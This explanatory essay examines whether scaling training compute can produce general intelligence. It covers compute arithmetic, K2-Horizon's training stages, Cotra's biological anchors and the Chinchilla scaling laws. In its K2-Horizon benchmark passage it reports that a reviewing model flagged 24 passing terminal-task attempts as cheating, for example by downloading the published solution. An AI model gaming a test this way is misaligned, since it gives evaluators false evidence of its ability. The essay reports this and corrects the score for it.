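# Whether training compute alone can yield general intelligence, and why new abilities can go unnoticed during a training run

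## How a large model is trained and tested

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind software agents that write code and operate computers for their users. They acquire their abilities through training rather than hand-written instructions. A developer sets up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, feeds it text, and runs a procedure that changes the numbers until the network predicts the text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, attributes the past decade's gains in ability largely to bigger training runs, which use more computation. Some researchers conclude that, with enough computation, the learning methods already known will produce general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. Others think these methods are still missing something.

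The longest stage of training takes weeks or months. If ability rises with computation, a model will gain new abilities during this stage, including some that matter for safety, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems unaided. Developers choose when to test, so a company may have a model with an ability that nobody there knows about until the next test that checks for it.

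### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token the model puts out a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it predicts. Over D tokens it is

L = −(1/D) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average surprise at the token that actually came. A model that gave every right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. In one training step the computer takes a batch of text, calculates the loss, calculates for each parameter which way a small change would lower it, and makes that change. Training consists of hundreds of thousands of such steps.

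Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which followed OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020, gives rough figures for how a model's loss relates to what it can do. A model that guesses blindly has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning only the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to about 5, correct spelling lowers it to 3 or 4, and sentences begin to make sense near 2. Humans score about 0.7. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a single training run. Branwen also estimates that always matching "he" or "she" to the right name lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, so a model can gain an ability that a reader would notice at once while its loss barely changes.

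Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find how the loss depends on each parameter takes about twice as many, hence four more. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares tokens with one another. That cost is modest for short passages and grows with their length.

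A recent open model serves for a worked example. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published six models together with their data, logs and hundreds of intermediate states. The largest has 379 billion parameters in a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some blocks of the network work on any given token. About 23.59 billion parameters are active at a time, and that is the N to use. Pretraining covered 15.10 trillion tokens, so

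C = 6 × (23.59 × 10⁹) × (15.10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about seven times the figure that Branwen quotes for GPT-3.

A larger model needs more text to make use of its size, and if D grows in proportion to N, the formula implies that compute grows with the square of N. Boaz Barak calculated in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) that a model 100 times as large would therefore take 10,000 times as much compute to train. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to N, D and C, are used to decide how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens.

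### One model from first step to release

The K2-Horizon flagship gained most of its knowledge in pretraining, which took 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each. The corpus covered web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and about 10 trillion of its tokens were generated by other models. Because pretraining uses most of the compute, the team used small experiments to make the main choices beforehand. They then let the run proceed, changing the data mixture once, a little before the halfway point.

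The model was then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text: long documents, reasoning, code, and records of software agents at work. Developers call this phase mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. The objective is still to predict the next token, so it makes sense to count mid-training with pretraining.

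Post-training uses different methods, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. The K2 Team trained five copies of the flagship this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure. They merged the copies into one model, then fine-tuned it on 330 billion tokens of worked demonstrations. The whole process took 13.3 days.

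Test scores rose considerably in those two weeks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a live computer terminal, the flagship passed 37.8% of attempts after mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and merging, and 70.2% at release. The last and largest jump came from a stage that used about one token for every 46 in pretraining, though its share of compute was higher because long texts raise the compute per token above 6N. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the same shift across the industry. Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, neither of which is included in the 6ND estimate of pretraining compute.

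It is harder to say how much of the jump was new ability. Before fine-tuning, the model sent 3.26 responses per attempt that the test software could not read, compared with 0.11 at release. That part of the gain looks like elicitation, where the developer gets better at bringing out what the model can already do. But the demonstrations also taught the model a new habit, waiting when the terminal stalled instead of repeatedly interrupting it. The final score is also slightly inflated. When the K2 Team had another model review the 500 passing attempts, that model flagged 24 as cheating, such as by downloading the published solution. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 66.9%.

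The K2 Team released its models for anyone to download. Commercial developers often use a new model inside the company first, and outsiders know little about that stage. OpenAI has published some details of it for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided that Astra might have reached "Critical", a level in its safety rules for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, where the requirement had previously covered only training and evaluation. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, with its *Safety overview* (2026). The model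 was already running during the 25 days between the company's well-founded suspicion and the formal rating.

### What developers save and what they watch

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one moment of a run. During K2-Horizon's pretraining, the system saved one about every 250 steps and later deleted most of them, keeping roughly one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. Checkpoints mainly let engineers resume from a saved state when hardware fails or the loss suddenly rises. On the flagship, they went back to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one 40 times. Developers can also start the next stage of training from a checkpoint, or test one to find out what a half-trained model can do.

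The logs kept during a run contain much less information. The K2 Team recorded the loss at every step, along with the gradient norm, which indicates how large a change the training procedure would make to the model. Every half hour, an automatic monitor checked the last 35 minutes of loss and restarted the run from a checkpoint if ten steps in a row stayed above 0.97 and at least one passed 1.2. Because the monitor responded only to high training loss, it would not detect a sudden gain in ability, which would lower the loss if it changed the loss visibly at all. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a much smaller project, lists similar measurements for a seven-day run: loss, memory use, the size of the parameters, and how evenly the work was spread over the network's experts. These measurements indicate whether training is numerically stable. Nothing on either list would show an engineer that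 the model had just learned to do something new, though two open projects can't establish what the largest companies log.

To find that out, someone has to load a checkpoint, give it tasks and score the answers. The K2 Team reported such scores for the flagship after each of the four stages of mid-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 70.7, 78.0, 78.1 and 84.9. The score rose almost seven points during the final stage, while the loss fell only from 0.45 to 0.41. Four scores are too few to show whether that gain came gradually or in a few hours. Branwen makes a similar point about the start of a run, when a model learns letter frequencies so fast that anyone who samples its output too rarely will miss the change.

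### Three claims about compute

People who argue about scale often run three claims together, and each needs different evidence.

The mildest claim is that compute is necessary, which hardly anyone in the debate denies. Branwen's essay describes a "weak scaling hypothesis", which he attributed, as an outsider, to the laboratory DeepMind. It holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, but that each piece will need to be enormous. Even on that view, general intelligence requires a great deal of computation, though better methods reduce the amount needed.

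A bolder claim, the "strong scaling hypothesis" of the same essay, is that compute is sufficient given suitable data and a suitable objective. On this view, once a scalable network design exists, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The claim depends heavily on someone finding that design and on the data being varied enough that shortcuts no longer work. A critic must point to an ability that no amount of compute would produce from any data we could realistically collect.

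Taken literally, the claim that compute alone is sufficient is false. A model trained on random strings would learn nothing useful from 10²⁴ operations or from 10³⁰, because the strings contain nothing to predict. *K2-Horizon* gives a less artificial example. The team trained two mid-sized models on the same 22 trillion tokens, a dense one with all of its 32 billion parameters active and a sparse one with under 5 billion active out of a similar total. By the 6ND rule, the sparse model took about a seventh of the compute. It scored 80.8 against the dense model's 82.8 on GPQA Diamond and 58.6 against 62.6 on Terminal-Bench, and both scored 25.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. To account for such savings, researchers use the term effective compute, which counts a more efficient method as if it were more operations. The habit of waiting at a stalled terminal shows that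 data matters too. Terminal-style records in the last stage of mid-training had 446 moments at which the screen had not changed, and the agent waited in none of them. In the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, it waited 70.1% of the time, and the model learned to wait.

I doubt that many defenders of scale mean the literal version.

Developers can also use compute to generate data, which makes the claims harder to tell apart. Other models generated a large part of the K2-Horizon corpus, and two models from other developers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, generated most of the fine-tuning demonstrations. The figure of 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations excludes the compute used to train those models.

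### What counts as general intelligence

When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI has several definitions, and whether training compute alone is enough to reach it depends heavily on which one is used.

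*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people and scores AI systems from 0 to 100%. The standard covers the whole range of abilities, so strength in one cannot make up for a serious weakness in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not meet the standard, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. By this definition, extra compute does not bring general intelligence closer if it only improves what models already do well. The question is then whether training can give models lasting memory or whether that requires a different design.

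Barak prefers an economic test, which is whether a system could work as an above-average employee in many industries, at least in jobs done remotely. He dismisses perfect exam scores as closer to a "parlor trick". In 2022 he guessed that such a system might need 10 to 100 trillion parameters and cost $50 billion to $5 trillion to train on the hardware of the day, and he concluded that scale alone would not be enough. He noted that small errors accumulate over a long task and that employers want workers who remember the previous week. Some of this is now out of date. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, while K2-Horizon's flagship handles 512,000. The flagship has 23.59 billion active parameters and was trained on about 640 tokens for each. This approach is very different from the one whose cost he estimated, and it owes as much to better methods as to bigger budgets.

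*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard for general intelligence, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Compute spent on practising known tasks could raise a system's scores on all of them without making it any faster at learning new ones. But one early surprise from scaling was a gain in adaptability. GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of GPT-2, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

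## The case that enough compute is enough

GPT-3's adaptability surprised most observers, including Branwen, who explained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* why it perhaps shouldn't have. Others have reached similar conclusions from the history of AI research, from mathematics, and from the fact that brains exist. Some of these arguments show only that some amount of compute would be enough, while a few include estimates of that amount.

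### From predicting text to reasoning

Branwen asks what a model would have to know to predict text really well. His argument has four premises:

1. Human writing draws on logic, cause and effect, and people's guesses about one another's intentions, so nobody can predict all of it without them.
2. Training lowers the loss by whatever means come easiest. After a model has learned spelling, grammar and stock phrases, more and more of its remaining errors are ones that only reasoning would remove.
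3. A model that predicted every string as well as a person does would need abilities equivalent to a person's.
4. With enough parameters, data and compute, known methods can bring the loss down that far.

It follows that enough scale produces human-level understanding of anything people write about.

The second premise needs a mechanism, because a model might just memorise. Branwen pictures a large network as many smaller sub-models competing to predict the text. Those that memorise learn fastest and do well early on. A network can probably store a table of tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, so a model trained on little arithmetic gains nothing by learning the procedure. But a corpus drawn from the whole internet contains far more sums than any such table could hold. Predicting them with the procedure takes less space than memorising them,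 so training should favour the procedure.

Branwen also argues that the last small reductions in loss matter most. If a model describes someone in a story as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead, the mistake adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to its loss. He compares this with human lives. Nearly everyone can carry a mug of tea without dropping it, and people differ mainly in rare decisions, where a single mistake can send someone to jail.

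The same arithmetic weakens the third premise. Loss is an average, so a model can match the human average without matching people on every string. An advantage of 0.01 bits over people on names, dates and boilerplate would offset a hundred kinds of reasoning error that each add a ten-thousandth of a bit. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next token less well than even a small version of GPT-3, which was plainly worse than them at reasoning. A low average loss therefore doesn't guarantee the abilities that Branwen infers from it, because his inference requires the model to do well specifically on the passages where reasoning matters.

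The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists several ways it could fail. The signal from reasoning might be so faint that training would need more text than exists. The necessary model might be impossibly large. The network design might stop improving at a mediocre level, or the model might keep absorbing facts without learning anything deeper. Branwen says the argument did not convince him until GPT-3 showed the loss still falling as predicted. He extrapolated that 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss per token from 1.73 to 1.24. He admitted that he didn't know which abilities would come with the lower loss, and that he knew of nobody who did.

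### Seventy years of precedent

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a historical case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He sees the same sequence across AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a more general method that uses far more computation.

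Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997 a program based on deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, a program succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games it played against itself. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks later replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton argues that researchers overvalue the knowledge they can add by hand because they plan projects as though the amount of computation available were fixed, even though its cost falls exponentially.

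Sutton's argument generalizes from past cases. If the pattern holds, methods that make good use of computation will beat methods that rely on built-in knowledge, but that comparison doesn't show that they will reach general intelligence. Sutton doesn't say how much compute any particular result would take.

The sample also consists of successes. All four problems have a clear measure of performance, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word, and for each, someone had already found a method that could make use of more computation. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the record but asks how far the set of similar problems extends, and what researchers should do about problems outside it. We can't answer him by generalizing from these cases, because managing a company or choosing a research question may not resemble Go in the relevant ways.

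The winning methods also depended on human inventions, including search, self-play and convolution, an operation that applies the same small filter all over an image. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still have convolution built in. The history fits the view that compute is decisive once a scalable method exists, but it leaves open whether today's methods are the last ones needed. Sutton himself doubts that large language models are the right thing to scale.

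### Amodei's seven factors

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote an internal document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Clever new techniques matter little, on his account, and only a few things matter much. From memory he named seven:

1. the amount of raw compute;
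2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and the breadth of its distribution;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal that the developer can score;
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable as it grows.

Despite its name, this argument requires broad data and a scalable objective as well as compute. More data and longer training are partly compute in another form, since both raise the D in 6ND.

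Amodei's own evidence is about the breadth of training data. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other text. GPT-2 learned from pages across the web and began to generalise. When he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern with a crude form of linear regression, although it had never seen that list. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern, starting with mathematics contests and generalising once the training tasks are varied enough.

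The list is so broad that the hypothesis is hard to refute. If a very large run fails to produce some ability, a defender can blame the data or the objective and keep the hypothesis. To make it testable, someone would have to say in advance what counts as broad enough data and a good enough objective. Amodei comes closest to doing so when he explains his remaining doubt. He gives a 90% chance of reaching what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Apart from wars and corporate turmoil, his uncertainty comes from tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Nobody has an obviously scalable objective for these tasks. Amodei has a commercial interest in the answer because he heads a company that sells such models.

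Patel pressed Amodei on why models need trillions of tokens when people learn from far fewer words. Amodei called this a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter. A language model starts as random numbers, whereas a baby's brain already has structure from evolution, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a single person's learning. Those two processes involve enormously different amounts of computation, so where training falls between them matters a great deal.

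### Ideal agents and living examples

The most extreme version of the claim is mathematical. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an agent that would need no further ideas if it had unlimited computation. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights.

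No real computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can determine in every case whether a program will ever produce an output. Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, avoids this problem by considering only decision-making programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program also estimates its future reward, and AIXItl uses only those for which it can find a proof that the estimate is never too high. It runs them all and follows the one with the highest estimate. Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. For l = 1,000, enough for about 125 characters of code, 2^l is roughly 10³⁰¹. *The Scaling Hypothesis* groups AIXI with methods that solve AI in theory but would need computers bigger than the universe.

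Hutter's result proves a version of the claim, for intelligence defined as earning reward in any computable environment, but it offers no practical guidance on how much compute is needed. It also shows that the question is uninteresting without a limit on compute, because trying everything would then be enough.

Living examples lower the estimates of how much compute is needed. The human brain is a physical object that runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, and it is generally intelligent. Unless something about brains is impossible to compute, a finite machine can be generally intelligent too. Natural selection found the brain's design through blind search, so proponents argue that engineers with enough compute could repeat the search and probably shorten it.

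Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to that last step in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if evolution produced intelligent life on only one suitable planet in a billion, every intelligent observer would live on a planet where it had succeeded. We therefore can't tell from our own history alone whether intelligence evolves easily or we were extremely lucky. If the odds are one in a billion, someone trying to produce intelligence by repeating evolution should expect to run it a billion times.

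They also looked for evidence that avoids this problem. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence on branches of the tree of life that don't lead to us, and our existence didn't depend on their doing so. This suggests that the evolution of fairly clever animals from simple ones isn't extraordinarily rare, though it is weaker evidence about the first nervous systems or the final step to human thought. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that whether the objection can be answered wholly or only partly depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. The brain remains a valid example however unlikely its origin, because it exists and we can estimate how much computation it performs.

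### Putting a number on the brain

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to turn these examples into estimates of how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. A model counts as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, developed the report from discussions with two advisers, one of whom was Amodei.

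Her simplest estimate takes one human life. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity, then growing up takes

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra didn't think this would be enough for a machine. GPT-3 had been trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and babies are born with a head start from evolution. Human-made things also tend to take several orders of magnitude more resources to produce than their natural counterparts. She multiplied by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, which gave a median of 10²⁷.

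At the other extreme, she counted all the brain activity since the first neurons. She assumed an average of 10²¹ ancestors alive at any moment, each with a tiny worm's brain that performs 10⁴ operations per second. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. This total doesn't include the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals, or adjust for the luck that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

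Her preferred estimates lie in between and combine the brain's speed with what was known about training neural networks:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α.

F is the computation the model performs to handle one second's worth of human experience. Cotra set it at around 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴, and KP^α is the number of learning episodes a model of that size needs, with α about 0.8. H, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. H may be about a second for a model learning to predict the next word, but could be a year or more for one that has to learn to run long projects by running them. Most of the difference between her three neural network estimates comes from H.

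| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, H around 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, H around 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, H around one year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
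| Evolution | All ancestral brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolutionary figure is too low. The medians span 14 orders of magnitude, and the weights are largely intuition, as Cotra acknowledged. When she circulated the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the numbers as "very much in flux".

Cotra reasoned that if a transformative model needed little more than the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft, some company would already have built one, since that training had cost only about $1 million. She therefore cut the low end off her estimates, which raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸. Her reasoning assumes companies knew what scale could do. Branwen, writing the same year, described an industry that mostly didn't believe in scaling and hadn't tried it. If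 he was right, the absence of huge training runs before 2020 is little evidence of what they would have produced.

### What it means to pass the lowest anchor

Years ago, training runs passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to a 2022 summary of Cotra's work by the research group Epoch AI, and K2-Horizon's flagship exceeded 10²⁴ in pretraining alone.

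It is less certain whether the largest runs have reached her adjusted median of 10²⁷ FLOP, since their developers rarely publish the figures. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶. Extrapolating from GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, gives a similar number. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites Epoch data showing that the compute available for a frontier run has grown 3.6-fold a year, and six years of growth at that rate gives about 7 × 10²⁶.

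But Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, so the fairer comparison uses effective compute. According to the same data, better algorithms have made each operation three times as effective every year. Over six years, that multiplies the total by 729, to about 5 × 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms. By this measure, the largest runs have passed every version of the lifetime anchor and are about a factor of 20 below the short-horizon median.

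PaLM refutes the crudest idea, that a network given one lifetime's worth of operations will become as capable as an adult. Today's training methods are less efficient than a child's brain, or they lack the head start that evolution provides, or both. Passing the adjusted median of 10²⁷ operations is weaker evidence, because half of the lifetime estimate's probability lay above it. If no model trained at that level proves transformative, the lifetime anchor loses roughly half of its 5% weight, and the other anchors gain slightly. The test is also slow, because Cotra defined a transformative model by its effect on the world, and a model could qualify years before anyone saw that effect. We can't tell from the compute total alone whether today's models already qualify.

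Alexander goes further and treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out too, because AI systems can already complete tasks that take people hours but are not yet AGI. That seems to confuse the length of task a finished model can complete with Cotra's H, which describes how quickly feedback arrives during training. Her short-horizon case depends on the possibility that skills learned from quick feedback carry over to longer work. If anything, models that learned mostly by predicting the next token and can now work for hours are evidence that they do.

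Cotra converted an amount of compute into a date by forecasting how fast computation would get cheaper, how much developers would spend, and how quickly algorithms would improve. Her central estimate was 2050, with about an 8% chance by 2030. According to Alexander, her forecasts of spending and prices were close. For algorithms, she relied heavily on a study of image classifiers and predicted gains of about 30% a year, while Epoch measured roughly 200%. Correcting the growth rates in a later version of the model moves its estimate to about 2030. Alexander adds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-scale network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. The date therefore depended much less on the comparison with biology than on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra said she had studied least. By these figures, nearly half of the recent growth in effective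 compute, measured in orders of magnitude, came from better algorithms rather than more operations.

### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) asks what people could build with a fixed amount of compute, rather than how much compute transformative AI needs. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, and memory and bandwidth grow to match. By 2020, laboratories that in reality trained models with 10²³ FLOP are using 10³⁵.

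He imagines five projects:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain. It trains on some 30,000 video games and on predicting text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) has 10¹⁷ parameters and as many data points. Copies of it break problems into parts and delegate them to one another, and an evolutionary search keeps the arrangements that work best.
- Crystal Nights breeds creatures in a simulated world until they become intelligent.
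- Skunkworks designs and tests machines in detailed simulations.
- Neuromorph simulates a scanned brain neuron by neuron, filling in unknown details at random, and searches through ten billion variations, each run for a year.

Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that at least one would transform the world within five years, and says he would give 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement. Cotra's combined estimate has its median near 10³⁵, so her probability for the same question is about 50%. Raising it to 80% would bring her median date forward by roughly ten years.

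Having five projects makes success look more likely than it is, because the projects can fail together. OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both need today's returns to scale to continue far beyond what anyone has measured. If those returns level off, both will fall short, and Skunkworks will lose much of its value because it uses OmegaStar as its designer. Crystal Nights needs a search a million times more efficient than Cotra's estimate for evolution, and its success also depends on how lucky evolution was, which is uncertain. The thought experiment assumes abundant hardware but doesn't provide any data. Amp(GPT-7) would need more than 6,000 times as many tokens as K2-Horizon's pretraining used, and Kokotajlo proposes getting them from all the world's video, audio and text. He estimates each project's compute in some detail, but he asks readers to imagine what the result could do and judge for themselves.

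Kokotajlo's most useful contribution is to take it as obvious that some amount of compute would suffice and propose that people argue about whether "large but not too large" an amount would. This makes it fairly easy to distinguish what each argument establishes. AIXI shows that general intelligence is possible if the computer can be any size, and the brain shows that it is possible in a physical machine of modest size. Sutton's history gives a reason to bet on general methods but no estimate of the compute they would need. Branwen's and Amodei's arguments bear on that amount only through measurements of how fast loss and test scores improve as training runs grow. Cotra and Kokotajlo do give estimates, but these depend on judgments about which reasonable people differ by many orders of magnitude. Predicting a date also requires forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms, which can't be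 derived from the biology.

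## What more pretraining compute buys

Since 2020, researchers have measured how the loss falls as pretraining runs grow, and their formulas can forecast the loss of a large run from the losses of smaller ones. The formulas don't forecast what the model will be able to do. A larger run also requires more text, chips and electricity.

### Two scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power law as the model, the data or the compute grows, so each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's width or depth hardly mattered. Larger models also learned more from each token, so the team advised developers to train very large models on fairly modest amounts of data and to stop well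 before the loss levelled off. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models had seen far too little text. The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion versus 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

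Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan's team did not count the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes several re-examinations of the disagreement and adds its own, which confirmed Hoffmann's advice.

Hoffmann's team summarised their results in a formula for the final pretraining loss L:

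L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model with unlimited text would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss. A and B set how large the terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

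The constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed, and that rounding had made the errors worse. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and the team's two other methods also pointed to roughly that number. The corrected formula agrees with them:

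L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Compute is 6ND, so on a fixed budget a model with 1% more parameters (N) gets about 1% fewer tokens (D). The extra parameters lower the loss by about 1% of α × A/N^α, and the reduction in tokens raises it by about 1% of β × B/D^β. The best split between parameters and tokens is where these two changes cancel out.

### A hundred times the compute

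Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Here is what the corrected formula gives for it, and for a model with ten times as much of each:

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss from limited size | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Reducible loss | 0.157 | 0.069 |
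| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.886 |

Increasing compute 100-fold removes 56% of the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by only 4.4%. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of about 50.

The second column is an extrapolation. Its model is more than 40 times as large as the 16-billion-parameter models near the top of Hoffmann's range, and it uses 28 times as much text as any of those runs. The standard error of E, 0.03, is also large compared with the remaining reducible loss of 0.069. With the constants Hoffmann's team originally fitted, the reducible loss would start at 0.227 and fall to 0.113. It falls by about half with either set of constants, but the starting value differs considerably.

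Neither the 56% nor the 4.4% measures a gain in ability, so the smaller figure doesn't mean that scale is nearly worthless. For a model like Gopher, with four times Chinchilla's parameters and a quarter of its text, the formula gives a loss of 1.992, less than 1% worse than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. The formula has no term for performance on exam questions or computer programs, so a developer needs a second relationship, between loss and test scores, to predict ability.

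Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, which is why K2-Horizon's flagship was trained on about 640 tokens per active parameter.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 was close to a public test of larger pretraining. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presents the model as OpenAI's largest and as an example of scaling up "unsupervised learning", which here means pretraining. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to spread the run over several clusters of computers because no single cluster had enough capacity (quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model). Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165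 days.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its earlier general model, and with o3-mini, a small model that it had trained to reason in writing before answering:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
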